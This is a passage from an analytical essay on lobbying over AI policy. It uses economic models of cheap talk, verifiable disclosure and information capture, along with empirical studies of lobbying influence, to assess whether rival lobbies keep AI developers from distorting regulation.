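| Preemption of state laws | Divided in 2025, perhaps less so by late 2026 | State legislators and attorneys general, safety and child protection groups | Residents who would lose a state law's protection |
| Copyright | Broadly united on training | Publishers, record labels, film studios, authors' associations | Amateur writers and artists, and readers |
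| Liability | A shared interest in limits, with different offers | Trial lawyers, consumer groups | Future accident victims |
| Data centres | United on faster permits and more power | Neighbours' groups, environmental organisations | Electricity customers across a region |

Opposition to preemption is probably the easiest to organise, because state officials already have staff and would lose power if Congress overrode their laws. Their resistance fits the pluralist account well and helps explain why the Senate so decisively rejected the proposed moratorium on state AI laws.

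On copyright, the developers' opponents are also rich and experienced, but they represent only rights holders, not everyone with a stake. Developers and publishers could agree on a law that required expensive licences, and both could call it a balanced compromise. The largest developers could afford the licences, and the largest publishers would collect most of the fees. But a small developer might be unable to enter the market, and an amateur writer might get nothing.

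Grossman and Helpman (2000), in *Special Interest Groups and Economic Policy*, describe a similar problem with free trade agreements. An agreement can do harm if it leads a country to buy from a partner what it could have bought more cheaply elsewhere. Exporters in the partner country gain and domestic producers lose nothing, so few organised groups object. A beneficial agreement brings in cheaper goods, which hurts domestic producers, so they fight it. Grossman and Helpman concluded that free trade agreements are most likely to succeed politically when they might be socially harmful. An AI bill that passes without a struggle deserves suspicion too, since the people it harms may have no lobby.

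Some people affected by data centres can organise against them more easily than others. Neighbours who face noise and construction have a lot to lose and live close together, so they can fill a council meeting. If a new data centre adds $2 a month to the utility bills of a million households, they pay $24 million a year in total, but no single household has much reason to fight it. Many American states employ a consumer advocate to argue for such customers before utility regulators, in effect paying for a lobby that the customers would not have formed themselves.

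Future victims of an AI accident are harder to represent. Trial lawyers help because they have a financial interest in keeping liability broad, but a lawyer needs a client who has already suffered harm. The people an accident might hurt in 2030 can't be identified yet, even by themselves, so they can't pay dues or sign a letter. They depend on officials to consider them, and those officials may have to learn about the danger from the developers.

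## Whether officials can learn from interested advocates

Premise 3 also depends on officials' judgement. Legislators know that a developer's lobbyist works for the developer, so they can use what the lobbyist knows and allow for the bias. If they do this well, a lobby without an organised opponent is much less of a problem. How well they can do it depends mostly on whether they can check what they hear.

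### What a bare claim can convey

Suppose the right deadline for reporting AI incidents is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10 days. The developer knows the right deadline but the official doesn't, and the developer always wants one day more than that. If the official believed whatever number the developer gave, the developer would add a day. If the official expected this and subtracted a day, the developer would add two, so the official can't believe any exact number.

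Economists call such claims cheap talk, because the speaker gives up nothing by making them and the listener can't check them. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that cheap talk can still convey something if it is vague. Here the developer can credibly say only that the deadline should be "short" (under 3 days) or "long" (over 3 days). The official then sets it at the middle of that range, 1.5 or 6.5 days. If the right deadline is exactly 3 days, the developer wants 4, which is equally far from both. It prefers 1.5 days when the right deadline is under 3 days and 6.5 when it is over 3, so it has no reason to lie.

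The further the developer's interests are from the official's, the less the developer can convey. As in the earlier deadline example, the loss in the table is the square of the error in days, expressed in millions of dollars.

| Extra days the developer wants | What the developer can credibly say, at best | Average loss if the official decides | Average loss if the developer decides |
|---|---|---|---|
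| 0.5 | "Short", "medium" or "long" | 1.6 | 0.25 |
| 1 | "Short" or "long" | 3.1 | 1 |
| 2 | "Under 1 day" or "over 1 day" | 6.1 | 4 |
| 4 | Nothing | 8.3 | 16 |

The official in this example discounts the developer's bias perfectly and is never deceived, but still lacks information. Letting the developer choose the deadline would be better for the public if the bias is mild, but about twice as bad as ignoring the developer if the bias is strong. A real official may not know which case applies.

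An agency can also learn more if its preferences are closer to the industry's. If the developer wants two extra days and Congress appoints a regulator who wants one, they are only a day apart, so the developer can tell the regulator more. The public's average loss falls from 6.1 to 4.1, even though deadlines are now a day too long on average. Groll and O'Halloran review research in which agencies become partly captured in this way because they need the industry's information, without anyone buying them. They add that an agency that relies heavily on industry expertise is more likely to hand over its rule-making in practice. An outsider would find it hard to tell whether an appointment was sensible or the start of that process.

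### Paying to be believed

A lobbyist can sometimes make a claim more credible by spending money on it. Suppose a developer asks for more time to comply with a rule. The extension is worth $10 million to the developer if it really can't meet the deadline, but only $2 million if the extra time is merely convenient. A $3 million campaign is worth running only in the first case, so the official can believe a developer that runs one, whatever arguments it makes. A $1 million campaign would be worth running in both cases, so it would prove little.

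This only works if the developer with the best case also has the most to gain, and with safety rules the opposite may be true. A developer whose model would fail a test gains more from abolishing the test than one whose model would pass. Heavy spending against a testing rule should therefore make an official more suspicious, if it changes the official's mind at all. Spending also reflects wealth, since a large developer can easily afford $3 million and a group of volunteers with a better case can't. Groll and O'Halloran note that when officials have little time to listen, groups may make contributions just to get their information heard.

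Officials can also investigate for themselves. Rasmusen (1993), in *Lobbying When the Decisionmaker Can Acquire Independent Information*, pointed out that a lobbyist has no incentive to be truthful if politicians never check anything. They don't have to check everything, though. If a successful lie is worth $5 million to a lobbyist and getting caught costs $20 million in lost trust, the lobbyist will tell the truth as long as officials check more than one claim in five. But officials can't credibly threaten to check claims about an AI model if they have no access to it or no staff able to test it.

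Some evidence suggests that lobbyists respond to such incentives. *Lobbying and Political Influence in Britain* examined 35 British government policy proposals from 2001 to 2007. The behaviour of lobbyists and policymakers seemed to depend mainly on the policy costs that policymakers expected, which gave lobbyists strong reasons to advise accurately or not lobby at all. This is encouraging for premise 3, but it may not apply to AI, where ministers have much less idea what a mistake would cost.

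### Helping officials who already agree

*Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Hall and Deardorff, 2006) points out that lobbyists spend most of their time on their strongest supporters. If lobbying were mainly persuasion, they would spend most of it on undecided legislators. Vote-buying doesn't fit the evidence well either. In one study the paper discusses, farm groups bought votes with extra contributions of only $180 during the debate on the 1985 farm bill, and $130 in 1990.

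Hall and Deardorff argue that legislators care about more issues than they have time for. A lobbyist gives a like-minded legislator policy analysis, news of how colleagues will vote, and help with speeches and amendments. This help lets the legislator get more done without changing what the legislator wants.

Suppose an office spends 10 of its 40 staff hours a week on AI, and a lobbyist offers an hour of research for every hour the office puts in. The office might raise its own time on AI to 15 hours, for a total of 30 hours of work with the lobbyist's help, and cut everything else from 30 hours to 25. The lobbyist has deceived nobody, so the official has no bias to discount. Policy can still shift, because legislators who agree with well-staffed lobbies get more done than those who don't, and other issues get less attention. The draft bill that Anthropic circulated in 2026 could help in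 this way, since a legislator who already wanted such a law would not have to write one.

Under this theory, poor groups fare better than they would if lobbying worked by buying votes. It predicts that legislators will welcome public interest groups that have no campaign money or voters to offer, if their research is useful. These groups still have to pay researchers, but they can compete on credibility.

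Hall and Deardorff also think lobbyists seldom try to deceive legislators, because most groups' interests are public knowledge and a lie can ruin a lobbyist's career. This is less reassuring when an AI company funds an advocacy group without disclosing it. *Transparency and Policymaking with Endogenous Information Provision* (2022) presents a model in which lobbyists also supply less information when the public doesn't know what the lobbyists want.

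This help can affect agencies too. Hall and Miler argue that lobbyists subsidise legislators who contest an agency's decisions. An agency that rejects a company's argument may therefore hear it again from a member of Congress, backed by the company's research.

### Facts that can be checked

Officials are better off when lobbyists provide evidence such as test logs, which a company can withhold but can't easily forge. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes research on this kind of evidence as separate from research on cheap talk, and its main result is much more favourable to premise 3.

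Suppose every model has a safety score from 1 to 10 that its developer can prove. A developer with a 10 will publish it. Officials then know that a silent developer has at most a 9, so a developer with a 9 publishes too, to avoid being taken for an 8 or lower. The same reasoning applies down the scale, until only developers with a 1 have no reason to publish. Economists call this unravelling. An official who assumes the worst about silent developers therefore learns every score.

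Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, asked whether officials need competing advocates. They found that one advocate may be enough if the official knows which facts are relevant and what the advocate wants. A less sophisticated official can still learn the truth from advocates whose interests are sufficiently opposed, since each will reveal what the other hides. In other settings, the official needs both competing advocates and scepticism about what they say.

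AI copyright disputes are fairly close to the case of opposed advocates, because publishers have their own lawyers, sales figures and experts. In safety disputes, a developer's critics usually don't have its test logs. Other developers may have similar results from their own models, but if those results would support a stricter rule, the developers all have the same reason to keep quiet.

An informed opponent can also fail to persuade officials. In *Merchants of Doubt*, Chiroleu-Assouline and Lyon model industry-backed groups that try to discredit the non-governmental organisations that bring scientific evidence to policymakers. An official who discounts every advocate's claims as biased may discount accurate ones too.

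Officials often have to make yes-or-no decisions, and *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) explains that this lets advocates withhold more information. If an agency approves every model that scores 5 or more, a developer only has to prove that its model scores at least 5. The agency makes the right decision but doesn't learn whether the score was 5 or 10, which it would need to know if it later considered a stricter standard.

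Lobbyists can also choose which true arguments to present. *Strategic Argumentation* models a biased expert advising a listener who can verify each argument but not how many exist. The expert exaggerates the case for the option they prefer but still reveals some arguments against it. So when a lobbyist admits that a proposal has a drawback, the official can't conclude that it has no others.

### When silence is ambiguous

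Unravelling also requires the official to know that the lobbyist has the facts. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) studied why managers are reluctant to release information even when doing so would not affect future earnings. *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (1988) examined investors who can't tell whether a silent manager has bad news or no news. In that situation, managers disclose only part of what they know.

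AI testing has the same problem. Suppose 30 out of 100 models are high-risk, and developers test half of the models, regardless of risk. Of the 50 tested models, 35 get good results, which the developers publish, and 15 get bad results, which they hide. The other 50 models have no results to publish, and 15 of those are high-risk too. The official therefore receives no results for 65 models, 30 of which are high-risk.

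When a developer stays silent, the official should raise the estimated probability that its model is high-risk from 30 percent to 46 percent (30 divided by 65). Assuming that silence means high risk would be a mistake, because more than half of the silent developers have low-risk models. But if the official restricts only models that are more likely than not to be high-risk, all 65 silent developers' models go unrestricted, including 15 that their developers know to be dangerous.

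| Share of models that developers test | Chance that a model is high-risk, after silence |
|---|---|
| None | 30% |
| 50% | 46% |
| 90% | 81% |
| All | 100% |

The official learns more from silence when testing is common. If developers test 90 percent of models, they stay silent about only 37, and the official would restrict all of them. Those 37 include the 30 high-risk models, but also 7 low-risk ones that nobody tested. A developer with a bad result therefore benefits when officials think it might not have run the test.

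Developers may also keep quiet because disclosure has drawbacks. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) shows that these stop unravelling only if they are serious enough that some companies would rather let everyone assume the worst than disclose. For a frontier developer, the main drawback might be what a competitor learns.

*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) gives the example of Anthropic's April 2026 announcement that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. The warning helped people who had to fix the software, but competitors also learned from it what Anthropic could build. OpenAI's chief executive called the presentation "fear-based marketing".

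In Ding's model, a laboratory has verified evidence of a danger and decides whether to publish it. Publishing it leads others to take precautions, but a competitor may infer that the laboratory is ahead and speed up its own research. A laboratory with a valuable lead has more to lose if the competitor speeds up, so it stays silent more often.

Suppose 60 percent of laboratories with such evidence are advanced, and a competitor speeds up only if it thinks a laboratory that warns is at least 50 percent likely to be advanced. A warning is worth $4 million to the laboratory that sends it, before costs. A faster competitor costs an advanced laboratory $4 million and a less advanced one $2 million. Under Ding's formula, the competitor speeds up after half of all warnings, and less advanced laboratories are one and a half times as likely to warn as advanced ones. If a government subsidy raises the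 value of a warning to $6 million, laboratories send 50 percent more warnings, but the competitor speeds up after three-quarters of them.

Officials who depend on voluntary warnings would therefore hear less often from the developers with the most advanced systems. Ding finds that adding a confidential reporting channel to the public one can sharply reduce how often a public warning prompts a competitor to race. But confidential reports keep voters from learning what officials know. A developer that prefers to brief officials privately may be trying to protect its lead, prevent a race, or avoid public scrutiny.

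### Requiring tests and disclosure

An obvious remedy, requiring developers to disclose their results, can leave officials knowing less if the law doesn't also require testing. In the example with 100 models, an official who heard nothing would now conclude that the developer ran no test, so the official's estimate would stay at 30 percent and the model would escape restrictions. The developer would therefore do better not to test, because a good result wouldn't change the outcome and it would have to publish a bad one.

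Polinsky and Shavell (2012), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, analysed disclosure rules for companies that are not liable for the harm their products cause. They concluded that mandatory disclosure is better once companies have information about the risks, but that companies acquire more of this information when they can keep bad news to themselves. Liability would give companies another reason to test their products.

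Requiring both testing and disclosure solves this problem if the tests are good. If developers choose a test that misses 40 percent of high-risk models, 12 of the 30 will pass along with the 70 low-risk ones. When a model passes, the official should still think there is about a 15 percent chance that it is high-risk. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) acknowledges that developers have an incentive to disclose selectively in model cards, the documents that describe their systems. It also discusses "safetywashing", in which a company meets formal metrics that do little for safety.

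The working group that California's governor convened after vetoing SB 1047 drew a similar conclusion. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), it called third-party risk assessment essential, because developers can only be transparent about what they know. It wanted assessors without commercial ties to the developers. Developers would still lobby, but officials could compare their claims with the assessors' findings.

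### When officials get too much information

Requiring more disclosure can create a different problem, because officials have to read what companies submit. In 2010 the legal scholar Wendy Wagner described "information capture", in which regulated companies gain control over a decision through the volume and technical complexity of their submissions. American agencies must consider the comments they receive on a proposed rule. If companies sent an agency 10,000 pages, staff who can assess 20 pages an hour would need 500 hours to assess them, and more time to look for omissions.

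Information capture can work even if everything in a long submission is true. Models of verifiable disclosure assume that officials can understand every fact as soon as someone reveals it, and information capture works because they can't. The length also discourages opponents, since a small charity has to read the submission before disputing it.

### What commenters tell agencies about AI

In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) tested part of this account on AI. They collected 13,698 comments from 40 federal dockets at 10 agencies. A docket here is a file of public comments on a proposed rule or a request for information. They dropped 10,452 comments that were under two pages long, mostly from individuals, and also removed mass-campaign duplicates and unreadable files, which left 2,664.

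They used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to extract citations, with separate prompts for hyperlinks, footnotes and reference lists, and checked its output against 101 documents they had marked up by hand. The model scored between 0.81 and 0.86 out of 1 on a measure that combines the share of real citations it found with the share of its finds that were real. They then sorted sources into research articles, legal sources, government documents and websites, and sorted commenters into six types using federal industry codes. An AI system assigned the codes and got 84 percent right in a sample of 100. They kept only the classifications it rated as high-confidence.

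Longer comments contain more citations, so the researchers compared comments of equal length. They also allowed for differences between dockets and for organisations that commented repeatedly. A business comment of typical length had about 4 citations. The table shows how the other groups compared.

| Commenter | All citations | Research articles | Legal sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business | 1 | 1 | 1 |
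| University | 2.4 | about 8 | 1.2* |
| Civil society organisation | 2.3 | 3.4 | 2.2 |
| Government body | 2.2 | 5.6 | 2.8* |
| Trade association or coalition | 1.7 | 1.1* | 3.3 |
| Individual | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

*Each figure is a multiple of the business rate. An asterisk marks a difference from business that could be due to chance.*

Universities, government bodies and civil society organisations supplied clearly more research than businesses did, and civil society organisations and trade associations supplied clearly more legal sources than businesses. Businesses relied mostly on websites and cited 83 percent fewer research articles than websites. Tran and colleagues suggest that companies and their trade associations may divide the work, with the associations making the legal case.

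The researchers found no reliable difference between businesses and other commenters in how much they cited their own work, though they had expected businesses to do so more. Of 779 commenters, 56 percent cited their own organisation at least once. Thirty-eight of them accounted for 55 percent of all such citations, and these were 13 civil society organisations, 10 businesses, 9 universities and 6 trade associations. When citing research articles, universities cited their own 40 percent of the time and businesses 16 percent. When businesses cited their own research, 64 percent of it had not yet been peer reviewed, compared with 38 percent for universities.

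Tran and colleagues conclude that there is little support for the idea that public comments alone are a means of information capture. Their results count against one simple version of that idea, in which companies overwhelm agencies with more research than anyone else can produce. But Wagner's concern was partly about volume, and comparing comments at equal length ignores any difference in how much each group wrote. Businesses were also the largest group, with 709 comments.

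Citations are an imperfect measure of technical information, too. A developer that describes its own unpublished tests may cite nothing, and an agency would find that description harder to check than a published article. The researchers also did not examine how commenters used their sources. They call civil society organisations "honest brokers" because these groups cited many kinds of evidence, but a group can do that and still cite only sources that support its own side.

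The study also covers only organisations' public written comments. A company could send the agency a comment with little evidence and give officials a detailed briefing in a private meeting. Many of the dockets had not led to a rule, so the study could not measure whether any of the evidence mattered.

### Whether comments change rules

Other researchers have studied influence on final rules, mostly outside AI. According to the review by Tran and colleagues, early studies found little sign that businesses had disproportionate influence. Later work by Susan Webb Yackee and others found that agencies respond to both the number and the content of comments, and that well-resourced commenters, particularly businesses, have more influence on the final rule. A survey of 115 former Environmental Protection Agency officials found that they valued comments with data and technical recommendations, which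 companies are often well placed to supply.

Alexander Love's 2026 study of 854 federal rules found that when an agency cited a comment, it made no accompanying change to the binding text about two-thirds of the time. Agencies often cited comments that they went on to reject, especially those from well-resourced groups. Love thinks they do this to protect the rule in court while keeping their freedom to decide. An agency's long reply to a company is therefore poor evidence that the company got its way.

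These findings are compatible, because businesses can fail most of the time and still succeed more often than others. It is harder to tell why they succeed. If an agency loosens a rule because a company found a real mistake in it, officials have used a lobbyist's knowledge in the way premise 3 describes. If the agency loosens it because nobody had time to check the company's 300-page appendix, that is information capture. A study that compares what companies asked for with the final rule would count both as business influence.

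## Whether spending on lobbying changes policy

Counting a company's wins is a poor way to measure what its lobbying achieves, because companies choose which issues to lobby on. Suppose a company lobbies only on hard issues, where lobbying raises its chance of winning from 30 to 50 percent, and wins 80 percent of its easy issues without lobbying. It would win less often when it lobbies than when it doesn't, even though lobbying helps. Conversely, a company that lobbies only when it is sure to win will look powerful even if its lobbyists achieve nothing. The Journalist's Resource, which summarises research for reporters, recommends methods closer to an experiment, because many other things influence a decision.

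### Ninety-eight issues in Washington

Studies of lobbying often start from cases that are famous partly because lobbying seemed to work. Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues looked for ordinary cases in *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009). They drew organisations at random from federal lobbying reports, giving more active ones a higher chance of selection, and asked a lobbyist at each to name the last issue they had dealt with. This produced 98 issues, from trade relations with China to the fees of social workers in nursing facilities. They interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials between 1999 and 2002, collected information on more than 1,200 organisations, and followed each issue for about four years.

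*Lobbying and Policy Change* counts everyone who wanted the same outcome as one side, whether or not they worked together. Most issues had two sides, one that wanted a change and one that wanted to keep things as they were. About 40 percent of the main advocates were government officials.

After four years, policy had not changed on about 60 percent of the issues. The book's synopsis describes this as 60 percent of lobbying campaigns failing to change policy, which is true but easy to misread, because when a campaign for change fails, the lobby that opposed it has usually succeeded. The figure also depends on how long the study followed the issues. Policy had not changed on almost 70 percent of them at the end of the first Congress, and the Progressive Policy Institute, a think tank, suggested that a longer study might have found change on more than half.

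Baumgartner and colleagues then checked how often the side with more of some resource got what it wanted.

| What one side had more of | Issues compared | Share that side won |
|---|---|---|
| Committee leaders or senior agency officials as allies | 55 | 56% |
| Recent former officials as lobbyists | 40 | 55% |
| Lobbying spending | 64 | 52% |
| Business wealth | 37 | 48% |
| Campaign contributions | 64 | 47% |
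| Party leaders or the White House as allies | 31 | 45% |

None of these figures is reliably different from 50 percent. Baumgartner and colleagues argued that if money bought influence, the richer side should win 80 percent of the time, or at least 60 percent. With only 64 issues, an observed rate of 52 percent is compatible with a true rate of about 40 to 64 percent, so their data rule out 80 percent but not 60.

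Their main explanation is that rich and poor organisations often ended up on the same side. Drug companies and AIDS activists, who usually fought over prices, lobbied together for a programme that bought medicine for uninsured patients. Each company put in $5,000 and each activist group $500. Everyone on a side gets the same result, so when sides are mixed, an organisation's wealth predicts little about whether it wins. Also, when one side brought in money and allies, the other side usually did too.

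A well-funded lobbying campaign can fail even when it has no organised opponents. *Does Money Buy Power* (Leech, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2007) describes telephone companies' campaign to abolish a 3 percent tax on telephone bills, which Congress had introduced in 1898 to help pay for the Spanish-American War. The companies paid for a coalition of nearly 100 groups, recruited consumer organisations to join it, and hired a former White House counsel. Nobody organised against them, and in May 2000 the House passed their bill with two votes against. But Senate leaders had other priorities, and by the next session the budget surplus that would have covered the lost revenue was gone.

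The two sides had very unequal resources on only 19 of the 98 issues. The defenders of existing policy were much richer on seven of these, and they kept the policy on six. The challengers were much richer on the other twelve and got a change on five, or 42 percent, which is barely above the rate of almost 40 percent across all 98 issues. Money may therefore help more in blocking a change than in getting one, though seven and twelve issues are too few to be sure.

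Baumgartner and colleagues interpreted these results cautiously, because existing policy already reflects earlier lobbying. An industry that won a tax break in 1985 and defeated a challenge to it in 2000 might look evenly matched with its critics in the second fight, although it had been benefiting from the tax break for 15 years. Many issues also never come up. The sample represented what lobbyists were working on, and was "certainly not a sample of what the public is most concerned about". Poor people's problems rarely appeared in it, because few organisations lobby on them. In their synopsis, they conclude that lobbying will not alter the balance of power unless the lobbying community comes to reflect average Americans' concerns much better.

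### When nobody objects

The table's comparison also leaves out 17 issues with no active conflict, because they had no poorer side to compare with a richer one. If Olson is right that large groups fail to organise when each member has little at stake, these are the issues where we would expect the most one-sided results.

In *Assessing Business Advantage in Washington Lobbying*, Hojnacki, Marchetti and colleagues (2015) reexamined the 98 issues and compared business with other advocates according to the opposition they faced. Four of the researchers reported in an article for Good Authority that business groups and citizen groups succeeded equally often when someone opposed them. Business did somewhat worse than citizen groups under President Clinton and caught up under President George W. Bush, whose administration relaxed rules on mine waste and overturned standards meant to reduce workplace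 injuries.

When no one opposed them, business groups often got what they asked for, such as money for army helicopters, while officials mostly ignored citizen groups, including some that wanted changes to the criminal justice system. This may be partly because the requests differed. The army already used the helicopters, so buying more was an easy decision, unlike reforming criminal justice. Good Authority also cites a difference in resources. A business lobby can pursue many small requests at once, while a citizen group has to save its staff for the biggest fights, where it is most likely to meet opponents.

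Issues that attract little lobbying are very common. Baumgartner and Leech (2001), in *Interest Niches and Policy Bandwagons*, used more than 19,000 lobbying reports to count the organisations active on 137 randomly chosen issues. The busiest 5 percent of issues attracted more than 45 percent of the lobbying, and the least busy half attracted less than 3 percent. Eight issues each involved more than 300 interest groups, while the median issue involved 15.

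This helps explain why researchers who study lobbying disagree so much about its power. Those who pick a famous bill will find hundreds of groups lobbying on it, probably with plenty on each side, while those who pick an obscure clause may find a single trade association and no opponents. The sample of 98 issues included both kinds, but crowded issues were more likely to be in it because active lobbies had a better chance of being selected.

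### Whose preferences policy follows

Another approach is to set campaigns aside and compare policy with what different groups wanted. In *Testing Theories of American Politics*, Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page (2014) used 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 about whether Americans favoured a particular change in national policy. For each question, they estimated the views of people with middle incomes and of people richer than 90 percent of the population. They also recorded which of 43 powerful interest groups supported or opposed the change, and whether the government made the change within four years.

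The views of middle-income people seemed to predict policy when taken alone, but the effect almost disappeared once Gilens and Page accounted for the views of affluent people and the positions of interest groups. They estimated that the government adopted a change about 45 percent of the time if 80 percent of affluent people favoured it, and 18 percent of the time if 20 percent did. They concluded that economic elites and business groups had "substantial independent impacts" on policy, and that average citizens had little or none.

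Newspapers reported this as proof that the United States was an oligarchy, and other researchers soon objected. In a 2017 reanalysis, Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien found that majorities of middle-income and affluent Americans agreed on about 90 percent of the questions. On the 185 where they disagreed, the affluent got their way 53 percent of the time and the middle-income group 47 percent. Such similar opinions also make it hard to estimate statistically which group officials listened to. Bashir (2015) argued that the model Gilens and Page used tends to understate the influence of average citizens.

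The replies weaken the claim that average citizens have no influence, but they don't show that influence is equal. Counting majorities treats a disagreement of 51 to 49 percent like one of 80 to 20, and many of the 185 disagreements were small. If average citizens usually get what they want because richer people happen to want it too, they would be worse off on any issue where the two groups disagreed.

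The result about interest groups matters most for lobbying, and the replies affect it less because the groups' positions had almost no relation to what average citizens wanted. But Gilens and Page measured which powerful groups took a side, not what those groups spent. A group might also join a campaign because it expected to win. Their data also cover only questions that polling companies thought worth asking, which are unlikely to include the definition of an AI incident, the kind of detail a lobbyist might be able to change unopposed.

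### Exchange, persuasion and mobilisation

For decades, researchers found much less evidence of lobbyists' influence than the public expected. In their review of the field, *How Lobbying Matters*, Garlick, Junk and Brown (2025) judge that this gap has closed within the last decade, thanks to better data and to research designs that can separate causes from coincidences. They describe lobbyists exchanging money for access and influence, persuading officials with information, and mobilising citizens or coalitions.

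Critics usually have exchange in mind. Jordi Blanes i Vidal, Mirko Draca and Christian Fons-Rosen (2012) studied lobbyists who had once worked for a US senator. When the senator left Congress, these lobbyists kept their knowledge of policy but lost their connection in office. Their annual lobbying revenue immediately fell by about 25 percent, as Bombardini and Trebbi report, so clients had evidently been paying for the connection. That doesn't prove the connection changed any law, since clients might only have wanted to predict how the senator would vote, or might have overpaid.

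Marianne Bertrand, Matilde Bombardini and Francesco Trebbi (2014) compared the value of connections with that of expertise by tracking what lobbyists did when a politician they were connected to moved to an unrelated committee. Lobbyists typically followed the politician to the new subject, as if a specialist in health policy began lobbying on defence because a friendly legislator had joined the defence committee. Clients paid for expertise too, but connections were especially lucrative. Bombardini and Trebbi add that connected lobbyists turn away some clients and protect politicians from damaging mistakes, so part of their fee is for being trusted by both sides.

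Other studies they describe come closer to measuring what companies get from politicians. One compared companies that had donated to narrow winners of special congressional elections with companies that had donated to narrow losers. Luck largely decides very close elections, so the two groups should otherwise have been similar. The winners' donors earned stock returns about 3 percent higher, which means investors expected the connection to be profitable. Another study found that when a regulator left a federal agency for a job at a company, the number and value of the contracts the company received from that agency almost doubled in the following year. The new employee may have helped through contacts at the agency or just by knowing how to write a good bid.

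An exchange can also affect how hard an official works, which voting records don't show. A lobbyist told Baumgartner and colleagues about an ally in Congress who voted the way the lobbyist wanted on a bill but refused to press other members to do the same. The lobbyist thought the ally wanted to keep raising money from business, especially the high-tech industry.

Persuasion is harder to isolate, because an official who changes position after a briefing may have learned something or may have wanted an excuse. It can also be hard to tell who is doing the persuading. Bombardini, Trebbi and their colleagues matched grants from corporate foundations with public comments on federal rules. A grant made a charity 76 percent more likely to comment on the same rule as the company. The charity's comment tended to use language similar to the company's, and rules that attracted more comments from such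 charities were more likely to change in the company's favour. An official who read both might reasonably have taken them for independent opinions.

Mobilisation seemed decisive in a 2012 Michigan vote on requiring utilities to get at least 25 percent of their electricity from renewable sources by 2025. Two months before the vote, a majority supported the measure. After a campaign against it, largely paid for by two utilities, voters rejected it by 62 to 38 percent. Some of the support might have disappeared anyway, since voters often become more cautious as a vote approaches, and a single case can't show how much the campaign contributed.

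All these studies show the payment or the outcome more clearly than the steps in between. In *Behind closed doors*, Garlick (2026) links lobbying to important policy outcomes, such as higher health care costs, but acknowledges that researchers still know little about how lobbyists influence legislation.

### Small changes in the odds

A study of the energy industry suggests how lobbying could matter even though Baumgartner and colleagues found little sign of its effect. Karam Kang (2016) collected the energy bills of the 2007–2008 Congress and traced which companies had lobbied on which proposals. Kang then used a model in which companies on both sides of a proposal choose how much to spend to estimate how their spending changed its chance of becoming law. The effect was very small, but the average return on lobbying spending was still more than 130 percent.

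Suppose a clause would be worth $300 million to a company, and $1 million of lobbying raises its chance of passing from 10 percent to 10.8 percent. The lobbying increases the company's expected gain by $2.4 million, a return of 140 percent. Yet in a sample of 98 such clauses, lobbying would produce less than one additional success, which nobody could distinguish from luck.

So lobbying could be an excellent investment for a company even if a legislator could hardly name a bill it had changed in their whole career. It could also be a serious problem for the public. If the clause costs everyone else $900 million, the same $1 million of lobbying does them $7.2 million of expected harm. Thousands of small changes like this could add up, unless other lobbies push just as hard the other way.

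Kang's figure comes from a model of how companies decide what to spend, not from their accounts. It is also an average for one industry in one Congress, and some companies surely wasted their money.

### Why companies don't spend more

Returns like these raise a question that the economist Gordon Tullock asked in 1972. If government favours are worth so much, why do companies spend so little to get them? A farm bill distributes billions of dollars, while all PACs together give a few hundred million dollars in an election cycle. If the donations bought the subsidies, companies could profit greatly by giving more, and we would expect them to do so until the return fell to an ordinary level. Legal limits don't fully explain why they stop, because many PACs give less than the limit.

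In 2003 the political scientists Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder concluded from this that American politics had too little money in it for donations to be a form of investment. If they are right, the argument depends less on premise 3, because there is little influence for rivals to cancel.

Bombardini and Trebbi reply that researchers have been counting only part of what companies do to influence politics. They examined 716 large American companies that had been in the S&P 500 at some point since 2000. For 2015 and 2016, they added up each company's campaign contributions, lobbying, the politically motivated share of its charitable giving, the value of its employees' votes, and the value of its connections to government. The total averaged about 0.05 percent of revenue. The median company's total was more than $2.6 million a year and the average was $7 million,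 while the median chief executive of an S&P 500 company earned $9.9 million.

The total is more than donations alone would suggest, but part of it isn't money the companies spent. The largest item is the value of employees' votes. Bombardini and Trebbi calculated this by multiplying a company's estimated number of American employees by $145.60, their earlier estimate of what a vote is worth to a politician. A company with 100,000 American employees would therefore have about $14.6 million of influence before it hired any lobbyists. Walmart seems to benefit from this in Arkansas, where it is based. It gives very little to the state's members of Congress, who have good reason to listen to such a large employer anyway. The total also values connections by the government contracts they are estimated to bring in, rather than by what they cost.

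Bombardini and Trebbi left out several channels of influence because nobody has good data on them. These include donations to groups that don't have to name their donors, advertising about policy, and fake grassroots campaigns. For example, the energy company Entergy paid $55,000 through consultants for actors to speak in favour of a power plant at New Orleans council meetings. The payments became known only after the council had approved the plant, and the city later fined the company $5 million.

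Even with a generous allowance for hidden spending, the total is small. These companies typically spend 5 to 10 percent of revenue on research and a similar share on marketing. With that allowance, a company with $10 billion in revenue would spend about $5 million on politics, but a tax clause worth 1 percent of its revenue would bring in $100 million. Better counting therefore resolves only part of Tullock's puzzle.

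Threats that a company never has to carry out account for part of what remains unexplained, because they involve no spending that Bombardini and Trebbi could count. A company known for carrying out such threats might spend less over time as its influence grew.

Poor odds are another reason companies spend so little on lobbying. In the example of the $300 million clause, spending a million dollars would only slightly raise the company's chance of gaining that sum, and the next million would probably raise it by less. Companies also have little need to spend when the other side hasn't organised. Low spending is therefore weak evidence that companies have little influence, since a company that got its way cheaply would also spend little.

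Elon Musk's case shows that spending as a share of revenue can be a poor measure of influence. Musk spent an estimated $288 million on the 2024 presidential election, about 0.25 percent of the combined revenue of Tesla and SpaceX. President Trump then gave him the power to dismiss government employees and close agencies. The spending apparently helped to buy Musk more access than any registered lobbyist has.

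### When lobbies cancel out

According to Premise 3, rival lobbies keep any one lobby from distorting policy. The evidence supports a narrower claim, that the richer side doesn't reliably win when two organised sides openly fight over a prominent issue. In such fights, each side usually has some money, some public support and officials among its members, and another million dollars makes little visible difference.

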